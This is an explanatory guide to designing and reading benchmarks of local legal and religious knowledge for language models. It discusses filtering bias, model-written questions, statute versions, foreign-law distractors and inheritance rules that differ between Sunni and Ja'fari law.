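| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 12.1% | No |

The filter removed most of the questions that OpenAI's models could already answer, so GPT-5's score of 34.9% doesn't mean that it can answer only a third of ordinary questions about India. On unfiltered questions, GPT-5 would probably have led Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 0.6 points, and o3 might well have finished ahead of Grok 4. Scores in different languages aren't comparable, because each language has its own questions.

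The main purpose of IndQA is to help OpenAI improve its own models. Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI executive, told Das, in *OpenAI's IndQA to deepen focus to contextualise Indian languages*, that the aim was to help the models understand cultural and historical nuances and to evaluate their answers. The filter suits that purpose because it leaves room for models to improve, but it can also exaggerate the improvement. It lowered GPT-4o's score more than it will lower the score of any later model that had no part in the filtering, so some of the gain since GPT-4o comes from the filter. The filter is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because GPT-4 Turbo had no part in the filtering and scored even lower than GPT-4o.

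OpenAI planned to publish results for newer models as it tested them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*. The launch scores date from November 2025 and don't show how well current models would do.

Builders who want a hard test without this bias can filter with models from several companies, or with models they don't intend to compare. They can also set aside a random part of the draft before filtering and report scores on it separately. The Iranian advice service should not filter, because it needs to know how often a chatbot gets ordinary questions right.

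### Localising English questions

*MELAC* also contains nearly 6,000 questions from six English tests. They cover school science, arithmetic word problems, everyday physical reasoning, pronouns and the professional subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. To localise them, Farsi and colleagues first used OpenAI's o4-mini to pick out the words in each question that needed an Iranian equivalent, and people reviewed its choices. The model then received a dictionary of these words with replacements suited to the context, and used it to translate the questions into Persian. Three Iranians with advanced English checked the translations and consulted experts on specialised questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

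Evaluators also rated the quality of four of the sets on a scale of 0 to 10. For translation, they deducted 2 points for a wrong word that left the meaning intact and half a point for a small grammatical error. They gave 0 if the meaning changed or became ambiguous. The average translation ratings ranged from 9.4 to 9.9. For localisation, they gave 10 for a suitable replacement, 5 for an unsuitable one and 0 if a word that needed replacing remained. The average localisation ratings ranged from 8.7 to 9.2.

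The weakest set, the harder of two sets of science questions, averaged 8.7 on a scale whose only marks were 0, 5 and 10. This means that between 13% and 26% of its ratings fell short of full marks. The share would be 13% if every imperfect rating was a 0, and 26% if every one was a 5. The fault may have been as minor as a foreign name in a question about photosynthesis, which would not change the answer.

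Even perfect localisation, like better translation, cannot add subjects that the original test lacks. A word problem about dollars and baseball cards can become one about tomans and pomegranates, but it still tests arithmetic. A localised MMLU-Pro law question can go wrong in the same way as the beer question moved to Munich. Localised questions are useful mainly for filling the sample plan's 50 places for culture-agnostic questions, whose answers should be the same in any country. They can also show whether a model reasons as well in Persian as in English, if the translation is sound.

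### Generating questions with a model

A language model can write 500 questions in minutes for very little money. Test builders have used models to write questions on Islamic law, among other subjects. But a model can write good questions only about what it has already learned. If it hasn't learned a topic, it will either skip the topic or invent a rule and put that rule in the answer key.

Suppose a region has 100 customs worth testing, and models A and B each know 60 of them, including 40 that both know. If A writes one question about each custom it knows, it should get all 60 right, while B gets 40 right and scores 67%. A scores far higher even though both models know the same number of customs. The test also leaves out the 20 customs that only B knows and the 20 that neither knows. A model that writes the test tends to raise its own score, which is the opposite of the effect of IndQA's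 filter, which lowers the scores of the models used for filtering.

*INCLUDE-2.0* suggests how much a model-written test could miss. It looked for questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of the questions about region-specific facts. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Some of these questions may have a wrong answer in the key. A model-written test would probably leave out the facts behind the rest, so local people would have to supply them.

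Questions written by a model can also miss what people want to ask. Hamna and colleagues criticise artificial and translated test data for overlooking users' real needs. A model asked for questions on Iranian housing law might produce 50 about the definition of a lease, even if tenants mostly want to know how to get a deposit back.

The risk is smaller when people supply the facts and the model supplies only the wording. *MELAC* includes 108 questions on Persian homographs, words with the same spelling but different meanings. Farsi and colleagues gave a model each word's pronunciations, meanings and example uses, and asked it to write a passage using both meanings. Reviewers then edited the passages over several rounds and removed those that didn't work. The advice service could similarly give a model the text of a housing statute and ask for draft questions. A lawyer would still have to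 choose the sections that matter to tenants and check every answer against the law in force.

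## Writing questions on national law

Law is the easiest kind of national knowledge to test. Legislatures publish their laws, so a question writer can look up the answer and cite it. These laws bind everyone in the country, including people who disagree with them. The answer to a legal question can also differ completely from one country to the next.

Suppose a seven-year-old buys a comic with her pocket money without asking her parents, and a test asks whether the sale is valid. It is valid in Germany, where section 106 of the Civil Code gives children a limited capacity to make contracts from the age of seven, and section 110 upholds a purchase if the child pays with money that her parents gave her to spend as she likes. The sale is void in China, where Article 20 of the Civil Code gives children under eight no capacity to make contracts, and Article 144 voids any contract they make. The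 question needs to state the child's exact age as well as the country, because both countries would uphold the sale if she were eight.

### Building Iran-Law and other national tests

Iran-Law, the legal part of the Iranian benchmark, has 300 multiple-choice questions. Farsi and colleagues recruited three experts with doctorates in law, who wrote the questions on various parts of Iranian legislation and then reviewed one another's work. This is a good way to catch a misread statute or a second defensible answer, because a reviewer with the same training can look up the rule. It works less well against mistakes that all three might make, such as overlooking a recent amendment. Farsi and colleagues don't mention a date for the law behind the answer key, and outside lawyers can't check the questions for outdated answers because they are private.

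For *ArabLegalEval*, Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write questions on Saudi law, giving them official regulations and sample questions from an Arabic exam benchmark. GPT-4 then checked about 12,000 drafts against a list of criteria and kept 10,583. Legal experts inspected only a random sample of these. The team tested GPT-4o only on Claude's questions, to avoid giving it an advantage on questions from a related model. GPT-4o scored highest, with 79.1%.

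Another result suggests that many of the questions can be answered from general legal sense or clues in the wording. With the ordinary prompt, four open models with 8 to 104 billion parameters all scored between 68.1% and 68.2%. Unless the published figures contain a mistake, this near-tie is surprising, because larger models normally do much better on questions that require factual recall. GPT-4o scored only 47% on Iranian law and religion combined. It may be better at Saudi law, but some of the gap between its Saudi and Iranian scores probably comes from how the two teams wrote their questions.

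Bar exams are another source of questions. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) presents *oab-bench*, which has 105 written questions from three sittings of the Brazilian bar exam in 2024, with the official marking guides. It uses recent sittings because the models' known training data ended before them.

Questions based on court decisions are harder. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 items built from the decisions of three Thai courts. A model reads the facts of a case and gives the verdict, the reasoning and the statute sections that apply. Other models then grade its answer from 0 to 10 using the marking scheme of the Thai bar exam.

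Singapore's test also measures whether a model notices that it lacks a fact. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, describes SG-LegalClarify, a set of 1,100 questions by legal professionals. In 760 of them, the writers deliberately left out something the answer depends on. For example, a driver caught speeding might ask about the penalty without giving the type of vehicle, the speed or the demerit points already on record. Models can ask a simulated user for the missing facts, but without web search, they asked nothing in about 39% of these 760 cases. Writers of multiple-choice questions can leave out such facts by accident. Before writing the options, they should list every fact that could change the answer and include each one in the question.

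The table compares four of these tests with Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which covers one branch of American law.

| Test | Law | Questions | Source of questions | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran-Law | Iran | 300 | Three legal experts | 52.8%, combined with religion questions | 2025 |
| ArabLegalEval | Saudi Arabia | 10,583 | Models, using official regulations | 79.1% | August 2024 |
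| NitiBench+ | Thailand | 1,670 | Court decisions | 7.78 out of 10 | November 2026 |
| SG-LegalClarify | Singapore | 1,100 | Legal professionals | 69.8%, or 77.8% with web search | November 2026 |
| Immigration Bench | United States | 262 | Experts | 75.4% | October 2026 |

These scores don't show which country's law models handle best, because the tests differ in format, difficulty and the models they cover. A model that scores high on general legal reasoning may still score lower on national law. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 88.5% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard but 75.4% on Immigration Bench, where it has the top score. Many LegalBench tasks involve interpreting a contract or policy supplied in the prompt, so they require less recall of the law.

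### Statutes that change after the key is written

An answer key can become wrong when the law changes. Chinese law denied contractual capacity to children under ten until October 2017, when the limit fell to eight. A question written in 2016 about a nine-year-old's capacity would now have the wrong answer in its key.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this problem in their earlier test, NitiBench, which used the Thai statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the current text, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. If Iranian law changed at the same rate, about seven of Iran-Law's 300 questions would rest on outdated text after two years. Some of their answers would still be right, since an amendment can change a rule's wording without changing its effect.

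To test how much the difference matters, the Thai team gave 13 open models the correct statute section for each case, either as it stood on the day of the decision or as it stands now. Reading the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 where the rule itself had changed, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them, and a model that read the new text wrongly awarded the sister the money.

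Few test builders record which version of the law their answers rely on. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions in October 2026. Only ten gave a full date for every item, and nine identified the version of the statute behind the answer. None graded models on whether they used the right version.

The remedy is to put an effective date in every question, such as "under the law in force on 1 March 2026". The answer key should also record the statute section, its version and the date somebody last checked it. One date is sometimes not enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) mentions a data format for legal rules with separate fields for when a rule is in force, has effect and applies. For example, a tax law could come into force in July but apply only to income earned from the following January. A question about it should therefore specify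 when the person earned the income.

A lawyer can then check the recorded sections once a year and rewrite or remove any question whose rule has changed. Models can't yet safely replace the lawyer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites an experiment in which models had to apply amendments to a statute. The result exactly matched the correct text in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments.

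Questions tied to a specific date can also show why a model fails. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models on 312 German questions that experts had validated. Without outside sources, the models did very badly on rules amended after their training data ended. They also applied newer rules to older events, and web search did not reliably fix either problem. Giving the models only the statute texts in force on the relevant date improved results on every type of question.

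When a law has changed, the writer of a multiple-choice question can use the old rule as a distractor. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) has a suitable example from Chinese inheritance law. The former Succession Law let the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place, and the Civil Code extended this right to the children of a dead brother or sister. A model that answers that a nephew has no such right under the current law may have learned the old rule but not the change.

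### Regions, courts and article numbers

In a federal country, a question can have several defensible answers. In January 2026, the hourly minimum wage was $7.25 under US federal law, $16.90 under California law and $17.87 in the city of Los Angeles. The writer should name the state or city, or specify federal law. Iran is a unitary state, but free trade zones such as Kish Island have their own employment rules, so the writer of a question about dismissal may need to specify where the employee works.

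Statutes also differ from how courts apply them. Section 242 of the German Criminal Code allows up to five years in prison for theft, yet a first-time shoplifter usually gets a fine or has the case dropped. A question should therefore make clear whether it asks about the maximum penalty or the likely one. The question about the comic sale has a similar weakness, since the sale is void under Chinese law but hardly any parent would go to court over it.

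Questions written from regulations alone, like those in ArabLegalEval, don't test whether a model knows how judges apply the rules. *ALARB* (2025) instead uses cases from Saudi commercial courts. For questions about court practice, the answer key should cite a statute and a judgment from the country whose law is being tested. Singapore shares England's common-law tradition, but as *SG-LegalCite* (2026) points out, only Singapore's own precedents bind its courts.

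Questions about article numbers are quick to write and have only one right answer, but they test something few people need to know. Someone who wants to return a child's purchase needs to know whether the shop must refund it, not that the relevant rule is Article 144. A model can also reach the right conclusion without citing the right law. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the law of China, California and Germany and asked them to cite their authorities. On questions about a single jurisdiction, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right conclusion every time, but its citations scored only 46% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong ones, so a test of article numbers would have made its legal knowledge look much worse.

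It's better to describe a situation, ask what follows from it under the law, and keep the article number in the answer key for reviewers. Lawyers need correct citations, so a test of a tool for lawyers should score citations separately. Even a correct article number doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the right version of the text.

### Answers from another country's law

Models often assume a country when the user doesn't name one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, and recorded which country's rules each response used. With no added instructions, American-made models used US rules in 29% of their English responses and Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese ones. Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed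 general. When told to give a single answer, the seven models together used US rules in 74.5% of their English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese ones.

That is a problem for an Iranian living in Germany who asks about German unemployment benefit in Persian. However, the prompts were much shorter than most real questions. The study also measured how models answer when the prompt doesn't identify the country, not how often they apply the wrong country's law when it does.

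CrossLex comes closer to testing that. Yang and colleagues wrote neutral scenarios and asked about them in several ways. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time. When it had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its conclusion from a shared list, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Both figures should be read with caution. The team kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on the answer, which removed many questions that models find hard and probably raised the scores. This makes the low matching scores puzzling, since GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of the matching questions even though their predecessors had agreed on the answers. Some of these failures may come from the format or the prompt rather than from confusion about the law.

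A simpler way to detect foreign law is to make it one of the wrong options. The Chinese version of the comic question could have these four:

| Option | Source of the rule |
|---|---|
| The sale is void | China |
| The sale is valid because she paid with her own pocket money | Germany |
| The sale is valid unless she chooses to cancel it | California |
| The sale is valid if the shop gave her a receipt | Invented |

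One wrong answer shows little, but a pattern over many questions can be informative. Suppose a model gets 120 of 300 questions wrong, and each question has one American distractor among its three wrong options. If the model chose evenly among the wrong options, about 40 of its errors would fall on the American one. The count would rarely differ from 40 by more than 10 through chance, so a count of 70 would be strong evidence that something other than chance leads the model to pick the American options.

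The reason might be that real rules sound more plausible than invented ones. Including a rule from another foreign country, as in the table, helps to tell the two explanations apart. If the model chooses the Californian rule far more often than the German one, plausibility alone is less likely to be the cause. American and Afghan law would be good choices for questions about Iran, because so much online text concerns the United States and many Afghans speak Persian.

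The foreign rule must lead to a different answer from the local one. Indonesia's legal drinking age is 21, the same as in the United States, so a model that answers 21 might know Indonesian law or might have assumed American law. This example comes from *Location Not Found* (2026), which also found that models gave the correct local answer but added unrequested American norms in an average of 17.5% of responses. Detecting this fault requires written answers rather than multiple choice, and *WildSEEK* (2026) has a scoring criterion for it. If the question doesn't indicate a country, an answer that presents US law as universal scores zero on this criterion unless it clearly states that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules.

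### From knowing the law to finding help

People with a legal problem often need to know where to get help as well as what the law is. In November 2026, the testing company Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published an evaluation of 23 models as a first point of contact for such people. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that the models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre.

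The evaluation used 252 scenarios developed with legal-aid experts and set under the laws of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models being tested could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An automated evaluator scored each conversation against criteria written by experts. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.4%, but its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

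The referral scores were low even though the models could search the web. Of the 23 systems, 21 mentioned a national legal directory in at least 70% of their final responses. Vals AI's experts warned that users given a directory may still have to work out which of the listed programmes serves their area. The criteria for referrals may also have been stricter than those for explanations, so the size of the gap between the two scores is less certain than its direction.

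A test with only questions about statutes would miss this weakness. The Iranian advice service could use some of its 50 questions on traffic rules and paperwork to ask which office handles a given problem. These questions also need effective dates. For example, a 2023 law moved many small claims from Iran's dispute resolution councils to new peace courts, so a chatbot with older information could send a tenant to the wrong place.

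## Writing questions on religious rules

A question on religious rules needs to name a tradition as well as a country and a date, as with questions about the noon and afternoon prayers. Inheritance shows most clearly how much the answer depends on the tradition, because traditions can assign the same heir different fractions of an estate.

### One daughter and one brother

Suppose a Muslim man dies without a wife, parents or debts, and leaves one daughter and one full brother. Under Sunni law, each gets half. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. A solver first lists the relatives and removes any whom a closer relative excludes. The daughter doesn't exclude the brother, though a son would. The solver then assigns the fixed shares, and an only daughter's share is one half. The remainder goes to the residuary heirs, mostly male relatives on the father's side,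 so the brother takes the other half.

Shi'a law of the Ja'fari school gives the daughter the whole estate. It sorts relatives into three classes, and anyone in the first class excludes everyone in the second. Children belong to the first class and siblings to the second. The daughter takes half as her fixed share, and the other half returns to her because nobody else in her class is alive.

Iranian courts apply different inheritance rules depending on the religion of the man who died. The Civil Code follows the Ja'fari school of Shi'a law, and Article 907 gives the whole estate to an only child, son or daughter, if no parent survives. But a 1933 statute requires courts to follow the established rules of the deceased's own faith if he belonged to a recognised non-Shi'a community. The constitution confirms this for Sunnis, Zoroastrians, Jews and Christians. If a man leaves only a daughter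 and a brother, the daughter therefore inherits everything if he was Shi'a but shares with her uncle if he was Sunni. The heirs' religion can matter too. If a Zoroastrian man's brother has converted to Islam, Article 881 bis gives the brother everything and the Zoroastrian daughter nothing.

A question about what the daughter inherits "under Iranian law" therefore needs to give the religion of the people involved. It should also say "full brother", because the daughter excludes a half-brother through the mother from inheriting under Sunni law too.

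### An inheritance test with a Sunni key

Researchers in Qatar and elsewhere have twice run QIAS, a competition for AI systems that solve inheritance cases in Arabic. *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which had 22,000 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote nearly half of the questions from fatwas on the website IslamWeb, and four experts reviewed them. The rest came from an online inheritance calculator. The winning team fine-tuned a small model, partly on inheritance questions, and got 97.2% of the test right. A team that combined o3 with two Gemini models got 92.7%.

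One sample question asks how to divide 12,000 dirhams among a wife, two daughters and a full brother. In the answer key, the wife gets 1,500, the daughters 8,000 and the brother 2,500. Under Ja'fari law, the wife would still get 1,500, but the daughters would get the other 10,500 and the brother nothing. The question doesn't name a school of law, and all six options give the brother a share, so a model that applied Ja'fari law correctly could not choose a matching answer.

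The second round required full solutions instead of multiple-choice answers. It used the 12,500 cases in *MAWARITH*, 500 of them for the final test, and the correct answers came from the same calculator. Solutions were scored from 0 to 1, with 30% for naming the right heirs, 30% for their initial shares, 30% for the final division, and 10% for recognising whether the shares need a proportional adjustment. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 16 teams scored 0.935. The runner-up, with 0.931, used a language model only to read the list of relatives and applied the law with an ordinary rule-based program.

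These scores are easy to mistake for the proportion of cases solved, which can be lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 in *MAWARITH* but got the full list of heirs right in only 78.2% of cases. The scoring also accepts any inheritance share within 0.1 of the answer key, so a model could give a mother a quarter of the estate instead of a sixth and lose no points.

It is much less lenient about schools. In the case of the daughter and the brother, a perfect Ja'fari solution names one of the two heirs in the key, which earns two thirds of the marks for heirs. It gets the daughter's initial share right and the brother's wrong, for half the marks on shares. It earns nothing for the final division or the adjustment. By the published formula, the total is

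0.3 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.35

The QIAS answer key follows the majority opinion of jurists, which the organisers list as a limitation. QIAS is a good test of Sunni inheritance law, but it is not a reliable basis for choosing a chatbot for Iranian Shi'a families.

### Religion-Rules and its 175 questions

Religion-Rules, the religious part of the Iranian benchmark, covers Shi'a, Sunni and Zoroastrian practice. To keep the doctrine accurate, Farsi and colleagues wrote 175 multiple-choice questions with the help of clergymen from each tradition instead of using translation. Clergymen also hear what ordinary believers get wrong, which is hard to learn from books.

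Even a clergyman's answer may hold for only part of his community. Iran's Sunnis include many Kurds who follow the Shafi'i school and many Baluch who follow the Hanafi. Shafi'i law requires a divorced woman to have a guardian to remarry, while Hanafi law does not, so "Sunni" is too broad a label for a question about her remarriage. "Ja'fari" can be too broad as well, because observant Shi'a follow the rulings of a particular senior cleric. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei ruled that a new moon seen through a telescope starts the month, but Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani requires one visible to the naked eye, so their followers can end the Ramadan fast on different days.

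The set is large enough to identify a model that knows very little about religious practice in Iran. For a model that gets half of the 175 questions right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Scores for each faith are much less certain. If the three traditions had equal numbers of questions, about 58 each, the margin for each would be 13 points, and two scores would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a larger gap might only mean that one group of clergy wrote harder questions.

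Fifty-eight questions are also too few to test many topics in depth. If they were divided equally among prayer, fasting, purity, food, marriage, funerals and inheritance, each topic would have about eight. A model that failed all eight questions on Zoroastrian funerals would almost certainly know little about the subject, but one that got five right might be able to answer anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths of such questions.

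### How IslamicMMLU was built

A much larger test covers the texts and law of Sunni Islam. Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, present 10,013 four-option questions in Arabic, divided into three tracks:

| Track | Questions | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quran | 2,013 | Give the number of verses in a chapter, name a verse's chapter, find a verse by its number | 32.4–99.3% |
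| Hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did) | 4,000 | Name the collection, fill in a missing word, choose the chapter, grade authenticity | 41.6–93.0% |
| Islamic law | 4,000 | Give a school's ruling, combine several rules, classify parts of a ritual, compare schools, answer where all options are correct | 45.2–89.1% |

Programs generate the Quran and hadith questions by selecting passages and wrong options. Some Quran questions ask for a verse that doesn't exist, such as verse 12 of a chapter with only 11, and the correct option is that there is no such verse. For the hadith questions, the team removed the chain of narrators at the start of each report because the names could reveal which collection it came from.

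The law questions come from a single 2,221-page encyclopedia, *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools* by Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. GPT-4.1 first sorted the book's 1,043 sections and found rulings in about 60% of them. Three OpenAI models then extracted the rulings separately, and a majority vote settled any differences. Another model, o1, compared the results with the book. It passed 85%, sent 12% back for correction and rejected 3%. This left 2,163 rulings on 797 topics, from which GPT-5.1 wrote the questions.

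A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed a sample of 213 questions with their answers. The professor approved 207, asked for small changes to three and rejected three, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school. The majority vote offers limited protection against such mistakes because all three voters came from one company and may misread the same difficult sentence in the same way.

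Many of the wrong options are the rulings of other schools. One question asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation, which is that it is an obligation on the community as a whole. The wrong options include the Maliki view, that it is recommended, and the Hanbali view, that it is an obligation on each individual. Like the foreign-law distractors in a legal test, these options show whether a model has mixed up two real rules.

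### What the models scored

Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models in early 2026 and averaged each model's accuracy on the three tracks. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 93.8% and GPT-3.5-turbo last with 39.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.5% on the law questions it had written, behind models from Google and Anthropic. This is some evidence that writing the questions didn't give it a large advantage, probably because the facts came from a book.

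Models built for Arabic didn't do especially well. Jais-2-70B scored 63.4% and ALLaM-7B 59.5%, while Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up Islamic texts before it answers, scored 81.6%. *Ansari* (2026) describes another assistant for questions about Islam, which runs on a commercial model and searches the Quran, hadith and a legal encyclopedia. In May 2026 it was first on the public leaderboard with 94.2%, though its 87.2% on law was below Gemini 3 Flash's 89.1%.

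The average gives Islamic law only a third of the weight, so it can mislead anyone who wants advice on religious practice. Claude Opus 4.5 came sixteenth on law, with 72.7%, but eighth overall because it did so well on the Quran and hadith. People often ask such assistants for practical advice. *Ansari* reports that, in 10,000 conversations sorted by hand, questions about practice, such as whether anaesthesia breaks a fast, were about as common as those about texts and history.

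Questions that ask how many verses a chapter of the Quran has are the clearest example of questions that don't test knowledge of religious rules. There are 114 of them, one per chapter, and a model can answer them all from a short table. DeepSeek v3.2 got 99.1% of the counts right but only 41.5% of the questions that asked for the text of a numbered verse, while GPT-5.2 got 81.6% of the counts and 98.4% of the verses right. A Muslim who has prayed daily for fifty years may not know that the eighteenth chapter has 110 verses. Verse counts make up under 2% of the overall score, so they distort it only slightly.

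The questions on authenticity matter more, because jurists base rulings on hadith they consider reliable. Gemini 3 Flash got 82.9% of them right, its lowest score on any hadith task. Even this score may overstate the model's ability, because the team used lines from Arabic poems as the fabricated hadith. One sample item is a saying about keeping company with a boor. A real forgery imitates the Prophet's style and would be harder to spot.

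### Questions on which every option is correct

In 800 of the law questions, each option is the ruling of a different Sunni school, and the question doesn't specify a school. One asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. No option is wrong, so Abdelaal and colleagues leave these questions out of the accuracy score and instead count how often a model picks each school. A model that isn't biased toward any school should pick each about 25% of the time.

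Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic models chose the Hanafi one 32–33% of the time. The team suggests that the Arabic models' result might reflect training data from the Gulf, where it says the Hanafi school predominates. That explanation is unlikely, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali and the other Gulf states also mostly follow schools other than the Hanafi. *Ansari* leaned towards the Shafi'i school, despite instructions to present the main positions objectively.

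With 26 models, a few will seem biased by chance, so the team set a stricter threshold and concluded that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a significant preference. Its chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts depart from an even split, was 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer to 35.6% of 800 questions, its value must be at least 48, which would also be significant. The published percentages and conclusion can both be right only if the test for GPT-5.1 used fewer than about 250 answers.

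Some answer options may also differ only in wording. In the question about the guardian, the Hanafi option is that the marriage is valid, the Maliki and Shafi'i options are that it is invalid, and the Hanbali option is that it is void. Three of the four options therefore fit the view that the bride needs a guardian, and a model's choice among them may depend on the wording. Over many such questions, a model that favors a particular phrase could appear to favor a school. The remedy is to use only topics on which all four rulings differ in substance, or to merge options that amount to the same ruling.

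An even split of answers among the four Sunni schools doesn't prove that a model is fair. A model that guessed at random would produce one, as would a model that followed the Hanafi school on prayer, the Maliki on fasting, the Shafi'i on marriage and the Hanbali on pilgrimage. The second model would give every user the wrong school's rule most of the time. Breaking down the results by topic would reveal this, and so would repeating the questions with the school named.

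### Tests with written answers

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) names a school of Islamic law in every question. Its test, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mainly on worship, purity and marriage. It asks each one for all four Sunni schools in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 items. One question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The answer is no in the Hanafi and Maliki schools and yes in the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools.

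GPT-4o scored highest, with 46% of its answers fully correct in English and 28% in Arabic. In English it did much better on the Hanafi school (56%) than on the Maliki (37%), possibly because more Hanafi material is available online. A test that asked only about Hanafi rules would have made it look much more knowledgeable.

GPT-4o also drafted the questions and answers from an encyclopedia, translated them and graded the results, which could have raised its own scores. People checked the drafts and translations, and its grades agreed reasonably well with human annotators' in English but less well in Arabic. All the models tested are now old, so the difference between schools is of more lasting interest than the scores.

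Atif and colleagues also gave three models a tenth of the questions with instructions to say "I don't know" if they had any doubt. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer about 90% of the questions and was almost never wrong. In English, GPT-4o answered everything under the milder version of the instructions and got about 45% wrong. A plain accuracy score would rank GPT-4o far above Gemini here, although a wrong ruling may do a believer more harm than advice to ask a scholar. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately would let each organisation decide how much caution it wants.

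*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) includes Shi'a law. An expert drew 271 questions and answers from 38 legal works of seven schools, including four works of the Ja'fari school. The team expanded these into 718 items on subjects such as contracts, family law and crime. Most items name the book they come from, which makes clear which tradition the answer should follow. But few people ask a chatbot what a particular book says, such as an eleventh-century manual's rules on defective goods.

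GPT-5 scored highest of the nine models, at 67.65%. This is the unweighted average of 13 task scores, though the tasks vary widely in size. One has 267 items, which ask whether a given book discusses a given concept. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 97.75% of these right but only 31% overall, which suggests that the correct answer is nearly always yes. Another task, comparing jurists' positions, has five items, so each is worth about 1.5 points of the overall score. GPT-5 got one of the five right without worked examples in its prompt and three with them. Those two extra answers added 3.1 points to its overall score, which rose by only 2.2 points in total.

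The test's questions with false premises are worth copying, because believers often ask about rules they half remember, and an ordinary multiple-choice question can't show whether a model would correct them. The premise of one is that a marriage needs four male witnesses, and it asks what happens if only three attend. A good answer corrects the number first. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such premises, and the worst accepted 86%. *Ansari* correctly challenged 96.1%, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5.

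### Other religions

Rules also vary within religions other than Islam. Many Ashkenazi Jews avoid rice during Passover, while many Sephardi Jews eat it. The Catholic Church doesn't let a divorced person remarry in church while the first spouse is alive, unless it annuls the first marriage, but Orthodox churches can permit a second wedding. Theravada Buddhist monks may eat meat if nobody killed the animal for them, whereas Chinese Buddhist monks are vegetarian. A test question about any of these rules would be fair if it named the community.

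MMLU has a subject called world religions, but a single score for all of them doesn't show how well a model knows any one tradition's rules. The AllFaith benchmark (Wingate and colleagues, 2026), which *Ansari* cites, tests how models represent religion when they answer everyday ethical questions, and in particular what they leave out. A model could mention every faith respectfully in those answers and still make mistakes about specific rules, such as those for Passover.

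### What the answer key should accept

Naming the school in the question is the simplest solution and suits multiple choice best. The writer should name the particular authority too if scholars within the school disagree. Asking about consequences rather than categories also helps, because schools use the same terms differently. In the Hanafi school, *wajib* means a duty one level below the strictest kind, while other schools generally use it for the strictest kind. Asking "Must she repeat the prayer if she leaves this out?" avoids the confusion. The question can also supply the text that determines the answer. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), which draws on 35 classical works, includes questions about a given passage, though these test reading more than knowledge of the rules.

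An answer key can instead accept several answers. This is fair to a model that follows any recognised school, but it makes guessing easier. Accepting m of k options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1/k to m/k, for example from 25% to 50% when two of four options are accepted. On the question about the guardian, every option would be correct, so the question would test nothing. Accepting several answers works better with written responses, where the key can require the model to name the school its ruling comes from.

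The third possibility is to give credit for saying that traditions differ. This is closest to what a careful adviser would do when a stranger asks. Elmahjub and colleagues report a similar recommendation from Malaysian scholars, who want AI systems to state which tradition they follow or to present answers from several. Suppose a woman writes in Persian that her father has died, leaving only her and his brother, and asks what she will inherit. The answer key could give 3 points for the Ja'fari rule, under which she inherits everything, 3 for the Sunni rule, under which she inherits half, and 4 for explaining that her father's religion decides which rule the court applies. An answer that gave only one of the two rules would get 3 out of 10.

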